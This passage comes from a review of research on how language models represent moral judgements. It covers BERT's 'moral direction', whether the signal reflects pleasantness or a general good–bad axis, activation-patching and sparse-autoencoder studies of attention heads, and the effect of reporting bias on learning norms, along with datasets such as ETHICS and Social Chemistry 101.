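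The random draws can also be read as support for the method, since two of the three gave correlations of 0.6 or more even though nobody chose the verbs for their moral content. The contrast between good and bad must therefore be fairly prominent among ordinary verbs in this encoder, enough to be the strongest one in some draws. Three draws are too few to estimate how often this happens.

More recent work builds such directions from whole sentences and uses labels openly. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) averaged the hidden states for 48 sentences about good acts and subtracted the average for 48 sentences about bad ones. They then projected 464 scenarios from five published studies onto the resulting direction, and the scores correlated significantly with people's ratings in each model. This is a reasonable replication of the basic finding with different material. But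 the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the result can't show that pretraining alone produced the direction.

### The labelled training inside Sentence-BERT

The 2022 result has a related weakness, because Sentence-BERT isn't a base model either. Its developers took pretrained BERT and trained it further on sentence pairs that people had labelled for contradiction. Google had also used such pairs to train the Universal Sentence Encoder. Plain BERT produces a vector for each token but no ready-made vector for a sentence. The simplest way to get one is to average the token vectors, and if the moral direction came from pretraining, one might expect it to still be present in that average.

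Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, made the comparison in the course of applying the method to five languages. Schramowski and two others from the original paper were among them. They ran the same procedure on several encoders, with and without the sentence-pair training, and correlated the scores with the earlier human answers. The results for English were:

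| Encoder | Training on labelled sentence pairs | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT | none | −0.13 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | none | −0.30 |
| mBERT (multilingual) | none | 0.65 |
| Sentence-BERT, large | yes | 0.79 |
| English BERT | yes | 0.86 |
| XLM-R | yes | 0.86 |

Training on labelled sentence pairs raises English BERT's score from roughly zero to 0.86. This is the most serious problem for the claim that BERT learned a moral direction from raw text, and the 2022 paper's headline figures don't resolve it.

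One explanation for the jump is that pretrained BERT already held information about right and wrong, but not along the direction in which its sentence vectors varied most. PCA can find a property only if it dominates the variation, and in a plain average of token vectors, something else may dominate, such as grammar or word frequency. Models that learn from context also tend to put "love" and "hate" close together because they occur in similar sentences. Training on contradictions has to push sentences with opposite meanings apart, which could increase the contrast that PCA then picks up. The labelled pairs could instead have taught the model something about right and wrong, but that seems unlikely, since the labels contain no moral judgements.

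The second explanation fits the rest of the evidence better. The multilingual mBERT reached 0.65 in English without labelled pairs, and a Chinese BERT reached 0.70 in Chinese. Hämmerl and colleagues can only suggest that training details or the amount of data explain these exceptions, but the exceptions show that word prediction alone sometimes leaves a moral contrast on the first component.

The 2022 paper contains some evidence from models without the extra training. When Schramowski and colleagues had plain BERT fill in the blank in "Stealing money is a … behaviour", it ranked "criminal" far ahead of any other word, and for being a good person it ranked "good" first. But the method is erratic. After the researchers set aside "common", which topped most of the neutral and positive lists, the top word for helping old people was "dangerous". They also gave GPT-3 two worked examples, one about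 killing and one about loving, and asked it the questions from the user study. Its answers matched the majority of people 86.48% of the time, compared with 53.98% for a random baseline.

Newer studies look at base models directly. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trains linear probes on plain averages of hidden states from pretrained OLMo models, the same kind of average that failed for English BERT. The probes find distinct but related directions for six moral foundations. Yu and colleagues likewise conclude that such directions emerge during pretraining and that post-training selectively rewires them. A probe can find a labelled property even if it accounts for little of the variance, so these results are compatible with the failure of PCA on untuned BERT. The labelled pairs used to train Sentence-BERT therefore probably did not supply the moral content, but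 they may well be why it accounts for a quarter of the variance.

In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) used about 35,000 tweets labelled with moral foundations to test whether sentence embeddings also sort text by the kind of moral concern, such as care or loyalty. Further training with the labels produced clear groups on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, with virtues in one half and vices in the other, while training without the labels produced no visible groups. Using only two dimensions may have hidden finer structure, but on this evidence the kinds of concern are much less prominent in sentence embeddings than the contrast between good and bad.

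### Moral approval or pleasant words

That contrast may not be specifically moral. The 64 verbs derive from the Moral Choice Machine's lists, which mix approval with pleasantness, so "cuddle", "relax" and "celebrate" helped define the good end of the direction.

Psychologists would expect PCA to find pleasantness. Since the 1950s they have asked people to rate words on scales such as kind–cruel, soft–hard and fast–slow, and the main component of the ratings is nearly always evaluation, from bad to good. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, placed 301 words on 28 such scales inside three Gemma models and ran PCA on the positions. In all three models, the bad–good scale contributed most to the first component. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found the same first component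 in the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models. Neither study tested the MoralDirection, and the Gemma models had been instruction-tuned. Even so, the results make it likely that PCA on emotionally charged verbs would produce a good–bad axis whether or not the model distinguished immoral acts from merely unpleasant ones.

Some of BERT's scores seem to reflect friendliness more than morality. Greeting someone scores 0.8 and helping old people 0.1, although people approve of both about equally. Hämmerl and colleagues found similar oddities when they scored lines from film subtitles. In their English BERT, "They're dying to meet you" scored 0.73 and "I did someone a favour" only 0.28. "Traitors like you!" got a positive score, probably because "like you" usually appears in friendly remarks. These examples come from a search through the sentence pairs on which two models or languages disagreed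 most, so they illustrate how the scores fail but not how often. The scores also handle negation badly, as those of the Moral Choice Machine did.

The weak results from averaged GloVe vectors are evidence against the pleasantness objection. Caliskan and colleagues had easily recovered pleasantness from GloVe, so if the tone of individual words were enough, the averaged vectors should do well, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human answers. The ETHICS pairs also suggest that the direction captures more than word tone, because many of them keep most of the words and change the situation. But the changed words are often loaded, and a simple count of unpleasant words such as "cheated" and "mad" could be enough to get the hide-and-seek pair right. Running that count on the same 966 pairs would provide a baseline for the direction's 84.16%. If the count scored 80%, the direction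 would have added little, and if it scored 55%, the pleasantness objection would be much weaker.

Direct controls have so far given mixed results. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that moral and non-moral sentences share one direction from unacceptable to acceptable in all 14 models it studied. In one Qwen model that Cho and colleagues studied, however, a sentence's score on the moral direction depended on its morality and not on its grammar.

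## Whether the signal is moral or a general sense of good and bad

Researchers who first looked for morality in embeddings worried less about confusing it with pleasantness. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) estimated the moral polarity of words from word embeddings and compared the results with people's pleasantness ratings for nearly 14,000 English nouns. It found significant correlations and treated them as evidence for the method, assuming that morally repulsive ideas feel unpleasant. That assumption is reasonable, but a method that measured only pleasantness would also correlate with these ratings.

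Whole sentences bring a further difficulty because they can combine several features. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong", is about a moral matter, calls for a verdict on someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". If a researcher finds a component inside the model that changes the answer, the component could be responding to any of these features. A component for moral content should affect answers about theft but hardly affect answers about bad manners, while one for evaluation in general should affect both equally. A component that detects the word "morally" should stop responding when the word is removed.

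*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) tests these predictions in seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models come from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and have 1 to 14 billion parameters.

### Pairs about theft, tents and hedges

Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs in which one version is better than the other by some particular standard. The table gives one pair of each kind in shortened form:

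| Standard | Situation | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | A child is crying at a playground | Comforting the child | Mocking the child |
| Prudential (the person's own interests) | A first camping trip is coming up | Inspecting the tent | Forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | A guest arrives at a party | Greeting the host | Avoiding the host |
| Aesthetic | A historic mansion has hedges in front | Trimming them | Hacking them |
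| Epistemic (reasoning and evidence) | A writer wants to cite a surprising statistic | Verifying it first | Trusting it |
| None (descriptive) | A harvest | After steady rain | After severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which category each pair was meant for. A pair stayed in the study if at least four annotators picked the intended better version and identified the intended type of standard (moral, non-moral or none). That left 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2, so the two groups differ as the experiment requires.

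Each phrase appeared in two prompts, once before "is morally" and once before "is". Both prompts began with two short sentences calling a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tyre bad, because a model would otherwise seldom continue "is" with an evaluative word. A phrase's score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus that of 14 negative ones. The gap between the scores of the better and worse versions of a phrase measures how strongly the model's predictions favour the better one.

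### The heads that move the answer

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, updates each token's hidden state layer by layer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. When a model completes "Mocking a crying child at the playground is", the hidden state at "is" has to contain information from "mocking", which attention heads carry there. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, has 512 attention heads.

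Activation patching tests what a single head contributes. The researcher runs the model on the better version and stores the head's output, then runs it on the worse version with the stored output in place of the head's own. Suppose mocking the child scores −0.30, and the score rises to −0.22 with the output of one head copied from the comforting version. The head's effect on this pair is 0.08. If the effects of all heads, ignoring their signs, add up to 1.60, its share is 0.05. In general, for pair $i$ and head $h$ with effect $e_{ih}$,

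$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}.$$

The division matters because raw effects are misleading. Liga and colleagues first compared moral pairs ending in "is morally" with descriptive pairs ending in phrases such as "is typically". By raw effects, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B responded significantly more to the moral pairs. But when they replaced the descriptive pairs with pairs about other norms, also ending in "is morally", the average effect across all heads was nearly the same for both groups (a ratio of 1.03, down from 2.25). The excess had come from the wording, the answer words or the descriptive content of the controls, not from moral content.

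The researchers tested the new pairs on the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral in the first search. They divided the heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs about other norms. A ratio well above 1 would indicate heads specific to morality. Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Before seeing the results, the researchers had decided to treat anything between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful preference. Both ratios fall within that range, so these heads contribute about as much to verdicts about other norms as to moral verdicts.

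The heads do not depend on the word "morally" either. Without it, they still carried four to five times the share that ten random heads did. Using "morally" without the two opening sentences produces a slight lean towards moral pairs (1.12), but "socially" in the same position produces about two thirds of that lean (1.08).

The first search may have picked the wrong heads, so Liga and colleagues chose ten heads again using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. They then did the same with the pairs about other norms. With the word "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and heads chosen on other norms favoured other norms by a factor of 1.01. Any two sets of sentences engage slightly different heads, and the difference for moral pairs was no larger than that.

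The heads appear to serve judgments of good and bad quite generally, including judgments about luck. They carried about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about other norms than on descriptive pairs, which at first suggested that they distinguished conduct from description. But the descriptive phrases were all about things, such as harvests and strawberries, so the team wrote new ones in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share of the effect on these new pairs as on the pairs about other norms. About half of the original difference remained when the word was included. This result is a little less secure because language models, rather than the human annotators, checked the new pairs.

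### How much the models depend on these heads

Patching shows that a head can change the model's answer, but not that the model depends on that head. To test for dependence, Liga and colleagues replaced the outputs of all ten heads with their averages over many prompts, which removes whatever is specific to the current phrase. With "morally" in the prompt, this removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Without "morally", the medians were 18% and 21%.

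The same removal had a larger effect on sentences from ETHICS, the benchmark on which Schramowski's team had tested BERT. The sample had 200 acceptable scenarios, such as training a dog to shake hands, and 200 unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the average difference in score between the two classes by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. This suggests that the heads' role isn't an artefact of the researchers' own phrases. Because all of the scenarios involve moral judgements, the experiment cannot show whether the heads are specific to morality.

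The removal reduced the gap in scores between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios much more than it affected their ranking. With one prompt, an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one about 90% of the time before the removal and 86% after it. Most of what a model needs to tell the two apart must therefore remain elsewhere in the network.

The heads' role also depends on how the model has to answer. When the prompt listed the two versions as options A and B and the model had to answer with a letter, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs, and in seven on the other pairs. The heads may partly serve to turn an evaluation into words like "good" and "wrong", which is a narrower function than forming the evaluation.

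### Features that detect the word "morally"

Researchers also search for moral components with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a hidden state $h$ as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set,

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where almost all the weights $z_j$ are zero for any given text. The vectors $d_j$ are called features, and the hope is that each one stands for something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. If a feature is active on moral prompts and inactive on neutral ones, it is tempting to call it a moral feature.

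Liga and colleagues found such features in all 14 of the autoencoders they examined. They then swapped the last words of the prompts for 91 of the features in Llama-3.2-1B, with these average activations:

| | Ends in "morally" | Ends in "typically" or a similar word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral phrase | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral phrase | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The prompt's last word affects the features' activation far more than its subject does. On the new pairs, the features were 70 to 99% as active for descriptive phrases as for moral ones, so a prompt about a harvest that ends in "is morally" activates them almost as much as one about a mocked child. Ending the prompt with "ethically" produced about four fifths of the activation that "morally" did, "socially" half and "logically" a third. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced hardly more activation than using no such word.

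This doesn't prove that the model lacks moral features, because the autoencoders could have missed them. They reproduce each hidden state fairly well but miss most of the small difference between the two versions of a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 predicted that difference less accurately than a guess of no difference would have.

The confound also does not affect some of the earlier work. In the Moral Choice Machine and the BERT experiments, every verb went into the same ten question templates, so the templates' fixed words cannot explain why "thank" and "murder" received different scores. The confound is a risk when researchers compare moral prompts in one wording with neutral prompts in another.

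### The models can still tell which standard applies

The models can often distinguish the five standards, even if the same heads serve all of them. Liga and colleagues ended the prompt with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for each standard, such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". After five worked examples, the models' top choice matched the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, it matched 54 to 76% of the time.

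Topic could explain much of this, because children and theft appear more often than hedges in the moral pairs. So the researchers also wrote "twins" that share a scenario but differ in who bears the consequence, for example driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In a median of 84% of the twins, the models gave the moral words more probability when the risk fell on someone else. A linear classifier trained on the main pairs also picked out the moral twin from the hidden states about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the models distinguish moral from prudential matters by more than vocabulary.

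The information only slightly influences the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the team estimated the direction in the hidden states that makes moral words more likely, then removed it or swapped it for the direction of another standard. The preference for the better version of moral pairs fell by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models, and the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. The team changed only one layer at a time, so the influence may be larger.

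The verdicts themselves reflect the distinction slightly. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt wording, the models preferred the better version more strongly in the moral twin than in the prudential one, and the preference was weaker in none. To that extent, the models weigh a harm to others more heavily than the same harm to oneself.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

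For a claim about pretraining, comparing base and tuned models matters as much as comparing norms. Liga and colleagues computed each head's average share on the moral pairs, then correlated each base model's shares with those of its tuned version. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.96 in six of the seven models, and 0.78 in Qwen2.5-7B. Within a single model, the shares from two random halves of the pairs correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, so tuning changed the pattern somewhat, but not by much.

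The ranking of individual heads changed more. The base model's most important head stayed in the top ten after tuning in four of the seven models, but in Qwen2.5-7B it dropped to 74th. On the moral pairs from the first search, tuning weakened the heads' raw effects in the small models, by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the three largest models, the effects changed by no more than 20% in either direction. So tuning mostly changed the strength of the effects and left their distribution across heads in place. However, the tuned models received plain text without their chat format, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they answer a user.

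### When one kind of good distorts another

Cho and colleagues studied the same problem by testing whether moral value affects judgments to which it is irrelevant. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication, and produced versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. In a second set, the grammar stayed correct but the price of an irrelevant background object varied. For instance, the nurse at the kidney donation wears a watch worth $25, $450 or $7,500.

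People rated grammar and morality almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05, but several models did not. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water. Its estimates of the background objects' value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and at no more than 0.30 with the objects' real price.

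The researchers then intervened on the moral direction $v$, scaled to length 1. Simply removing it gave unreliable results, so they reversed it, replacing each hidden state $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - 2(h \cdot v)\,v.$$

The price estimates improved, from a correlation of 0.20 with real prices to 0.55 at the best layer, and so did the grammar ratings, because moral information had been interfering with both. The moral direction also overlapped with the price and grammar directions in the base versions of the three models Cho and colleagues checked, so instruction tuning did not create the overlap. They suspect it comes from the many uses of the word "good" in pretraining text, which would push different kinds of value towards a shared representation. Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar entanglement among ordinary adjectives. Shifting the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" made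 a model more likely to associate winter with "kind" than with "cruel".

These results fit a shared axis of good and bad, but the distortion ran in one direction. Bad grammar and cheap watches barely affected the moral ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.91 or higher. If the models had only an undifferentiated sense of good, each kind of value should affect ratings of the others. The asymmetry may mean that the models represent moral value more strongly or distinctly, or it may reflect the materials, because selling fake cancer drugs is far more striking than a missing verb. Not every model showed the distortion in grammar, since Qwen3 32B's grammar ratings were almost independent of morality, with a correlation of 0.04.

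### What remains of the moral direction

The "moral direction" in BERT now looks less specifically moral than its name suggests. Liga and colleagues built one good–bad direction from moral pairs and another from pairs about other norms, including sentences about tents, hedges and party hosts. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.72 to 0.94, so a researcher could recover most of a "moral direction" from the pairs about other norms. Adding the direction from those pairs to the models' hidden states also shifted the moral verdicts of all 14 models. BERT is an older and different kind of model, but the same probably holds for its direction, since the verbs used to build it mixed approval with pleasantness.

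Schramowski and colleagues' finding that BERT's scores agree with people's answers still holds. A general sense of good and bad, combined with detailed knowledge of what people say about particular acts, can reproduce many moral verdicts. It should fail where standards conflict, as with a lie that spares someone's feelings or a fraud that enriches the person who commits it. Each of the 227 pairs was built around a single standard, so the pairs don't test which standard prevails when two conflict.

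### Two views from moral psychology

Psychologists have disputed for decades whether people have a separate faculty for moral judgment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts, Elliot Turiel argued from the 1970s on that morality is a separate domain, concerned with harm, justice and rights. His group asked children about transgressions such as hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school. The children called both wrong, but most said that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or in another school, but wearing pyjamas would not. Children often made this distinction before they turned four.

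Jonathan Haidt, and separately Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, treat moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity for evaluating conduct. Part of the case against Turiel comes from comparing cultures. Richard Shweder found that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, judged it a serious moral wrong for a son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that these Hindus saw a harm that Americans did not, because they believed the meal would deny the father's soul salvation. Haidt then tested stories designed to be harmless, such as a family eating its dead dog. Some people still judged the acts morally wrong, more often in Recife, Brazil, than in Philadelphia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Turiel's questions identify moral judgments. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys research that has led many to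 conclude that moral judgment is neither a distinctive kind of judgment nor the product of one identifiable process.

The shared heads resemble the general capacity that Haidt, Sripada and Stich describe. But they don't refute Turiel's view, even as an account of the models, because the children in Turiel's studies also called both kinds of act "wrong" and distinguished them only when answering follow-up questions. The prompts for a verdict resemble the first question. The "is a matter of" prompt is closer to the follow-up questions, and the models did separate the standards when given that prompt. A more direct test would add permission to the sentence: "Hitting a classmate, which the teacher allows, is" and "Wearing pyjamas to school, which the teacher allows, is". If permission raised the score for wearing pyjamas much more than the score for hitting, the model would have picked up Turiel's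 distinction from text.

The materials also lean towards Turiel's definition. Liga and colleagues told their annotators that the moral standard concerns effects on other people, and their moral pairs cover harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty. The son's haircut doesn't fit easily into any of these. Studies that look for a separate direction for each moral foundation are better suited to testing whether offences against purity or tradition have their own representation. Yu and colleagues ran one such study, which also included ordinary social norms for contrast.

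## Norms that people rarely write down

Research on moral embeddings usually takes its examples from acts that people write about constantly, such as murder, theft and lying. Hardly anyone writes that you shouldn't push strangers down the stairs, because every reader already knows it. People disagree about eating meat, so they argue about it at length. A model that learns only from text could therefore have better evidence about disputed norms than about universal ones.

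### How text misstates the world

Reporting bias is the tendency of text to mention what is notable and leave out what everyone takes for granted. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), demonstrated it with Google's counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
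| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

If these counts matched how often things happen, people would murder about four times as often as they breathe and be late fifteen times as often as they are on time. Mentions of accidents are distorted in the same way. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million miles, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

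Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias in what people write down. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, so people rarely mention that a man has two legs. The other is that some subjects interest people even when they are rare. The bias also varies by genre, since sports pages and business pages overreport different things.

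### Whether language models fill the gaps

A neural network can combine what it learns from many contexts, so its predictions don't have to match raw word counts. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether this is enough to correct for the difference between how often things are written about and how often they happen. They used US statistics to estimate how often people do various things, from blinking to being murdered, and compared these frequencies with the scores that BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT trained on more text) gave to verbs in sentences such as "The person is …". The KL divergence from the estimated frequencies, which would be zero for a perfect match, was 2.94 for plain word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were less accurate than the counts. The models did better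 than the counts on some everyday actions, such as eating, but they exaggerated dying even more than the text did, and BERT's top verb after "The person is" was "killed".

The other two experiments gave mixed results. In one, the models had to choose the likelier cause or effect of an everyday event. The largest GPT-2 did best, with 61% right, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common answer. When asked to continue a story about a man turning on a tap, it once described a spray of blood. In the last experiment, the large BERT model correctly guessed missing colour words in Wikipedia sentences 56% of the time, compared with 36% for a baseline that gave each noun its most common colour. Further training on more than a million such sentences raised this to 70%.

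Those models are now outdated, but two newer studies have tested related abilities in recent base models. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested which sentence in a minimal pair 35 base models gave the higher probability. One set of sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends in "doctor" (typical), "patient" or "guest" (odd but possible), or "medication" or "stamp" (impossible). The models generally gave "doctor" a higher probability than "stamp". But on pairs like "guest" and "medication", where the impossible word fits the topic and the possible one doesn't, every model scored at or below chance. Larger models did no better. In Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance during training, even at 12 billion parameters.

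*Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make finer distinctions between events that are all plausible, such as how likely it is that someone thanking their boss means it, and how likely that they are in tears. Of the study's 28 combinations of model and method, eight used base models. For these, the researchers inserted each possible rating, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", before the event and took the rating after which the model gave the event the highest probability. They then measured agreement with American participants by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. No base model exceeded 0.4 on both typical and atypical events, and the only system that did was GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning. These results probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because many of the items are borderline. A majority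 of participants called the supposedly typical event likely and the atypical one unlikely in only 36% of the newly written pairs.

Recent base models can distinguish ordinary events from bizarre ones, but they still rely heavily on whether a word suits the topic. Neither study compares a model's probabilities with real-world frequencies, so it is unclear whether a current base model would overestimate how common murder is as much as BERT did.

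### From unstated facts to unstated norms

Reporting bias is less of a problem for many norms than it is for facts, because a model can learn a norm from how people judge an act when they write about it. People seldom state the rule against murder, but news reports of murders describe arrests, trials and grief. A model that badly overestimates how often people kill each other can still learn that people condemn it.

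The harder cases are acts so ordinary and so widely approved that people write about them mainly when something goes wrong. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions somebody helps an elderly neighbour, and that ten of these end in an injury. If people write about half of the bad outcomes but only 1% of the good ones, the share of bad outcomes in the text is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.5}{10 \times 0.5 + 990 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34,$$

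although the real share is 1%. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism could help explain why BERT completed "Helping old people is a … behaviour" with "dangerous".

A model could still learn a norm that nobody states, for instance from how characters in stories react when someone breaks it. If a man in a novel shoves a stranger down the stairs at a station, passers-by shout, someone calls an ambulance and the police lead the man away. To predict such sentences well, the model has to give "arrested" a higher probability after a shove than after a stumble. Gordon and Van Durme list other ways that text reveals unstated knowledge. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "He knocked her over and didn't even apologise" implies that people should apologise when they knock someone over.

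This kind of evidence has two weaknesses. People weep and apologise after both accidents and crimes, so a model may learn that an event is bad without learning that anyone did wrong. That would fit Liga and colleagues' finding that the same attention heads contribute to verdicts on conduct and on luck. The hints can also be subtle. When Shwartz and Choi added sentences like "but surprisingly it didn't" to their test of causes and effects, accuracy usually fell, because the models gave too little weight to the word "not".

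Chi and colleagues tested a hint that depends on a norm. On hearing "Anahita thanked her boss. And hey, guess what, she meant it!", people tend to conclude that Anahita usually doesn't mean it. Their conclusions were stronger when they reflected badly on the person, which in this case requires knowing that thanks should be sincere. Only six of the 28 combinations of model and method produced statistically significant shifts in both directions, towards concluding that the person usually doesn't do something typical and that they do something atypical more often than expected. Four of the six were larger models reasoning step by step. The study tested the interpretation of single hints, so a model might still learn a norm from thousands of hints that it could not interpret one at a time.

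The other way is to generalise from norms that people do state. Plenty of text condemns injuring people, and plenty describes injuries from falls, so a model could condemn the push on the stairs without an example of one in its training text. But a model can also generalise too far from things that resemble each other. Shwartz and Choi suggest that their models often confused colours for this reason. The low score for eating meat on BERT's moral direction may have a similar cause, since the phrase resembles much worse ones. A model that relies on topic, as those in the *Sherlock Holmes* study did, might even disapprove of carrying a stranger down the stairs.

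A model could learn that pushing someone is wrong from stories about pushing, or by generalising from broader condemnations of injury. Researchers could separate these two routes by removing every story about pushing from the pretraining text and keeping the general condemnations. If the trained model still described pushing as wrong, it must have generalised. Experiments that compare stories with bare rules as training text come close to this design.

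### Writing the missing norms down

Another remedy is to pay people to write down what usually goes unsaid. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied this for image captions, which rarely mention how many objects there are or which object is to the left of another. Larger models and more data did not make up for the omission, but captions helped when their writers were told to include these details. The models in the study learn from images as well as text, so the parallel with norms is loose.

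*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected such norms by asking crowd workers to write them down. The workers were given 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Another 30,000 came from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 came from the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, workers wrote one to five rules of thumb, as if explaining the basics of acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. One rule written for "Punching someone" was "It is unacceptable to injure a person", and another rule in the collection is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

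Workers wrote 292,000 rules and labelled them for attributes such as moral foundation, legality and how many people would agree. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America. The method removes only part of the reporting bias, because workers stated rules that normally go unsaid, but most of the situations they worked from were ones that somebody had thought worth confessing or asking about.

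*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which was built more to test models than to teach them. It contains more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality, and it supplied test items for several of the experiments on BERT and later models. Workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short commonsense scenarios in pairs, with the narrator doing something clearly wrong in only one of them. Other workers relabelled these scenarios, and the researchers discarded those that caused disagreement. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and each had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Annotators in India matched the commonsense labels 93.9% of the time, so most but not all of these norms hold well outside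 the countries where the workers lived.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi to predict people's moral judgements. They started with an 11-billion-parameter language model that already specialised in commonsense questions and trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong. On unseen examples from the same collection, it gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models trained on web text lack moral sense and need explicit teaching.

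The 33-point gap reflects more than the norms that text had left out. Delphi also learned the collection's style of question, its stock answers and its annotators' habits, while GPT-3 was given only a prompt. GPT-3 had done much better on the simpler questions from Schramowski's team, so scores also depend heavily on the choice of questions.

The ETHICS results give a better idea of where the knowledge comes from. The table shows percent accuracy on commonsense morality, where guessing gets 50. The hard test contains examples selected to be difficult for trained models.

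| System | How it learned the task | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | ETHICS training examples | 62.9 | 44.0 |
| BERT-base | ETHICS training examples | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| BERT-large | ETHICS training examples | 88.5 | 51.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | ETHICS training examples | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3 | a few examples in the prompt | 73.3 | 66.0 |

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have the same architecture and were trained on the same moral labels, but RoBERTa's pretraining text was about ten times larger. RoBERTa scored 12 points higher on the hard test. The labels can't explain that difference, so pretraining must have supplied something useful for moral judgement, whether norms or knowledge of the situations they apply to.

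GPT-3 trailed every version of BERT on the normal test but led on the hard one. Part of the BERT models' advantage on the normal test therefore probably came from patterns in how workers wrote the examples. The comparison is a little unfair to the BERT models, because the selection of hard examples may count against them more than against GPT-3.

### Absent from the model or missed by the prompt

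When a base model gives a wrong moral answer, the model may lack the norm, or the prompt may have failed to draw it out. It can be hard to tell which, as when BERT described helping old people as "dangerous". If the log probabilities that Schramowski and colleagues published are natural logarithms, as is usual, "dangerous" and "normal" each received about 4.5% and "good" 3.7%. These probabilities are low and close together, so a slightly different sentence might have put "good" first.

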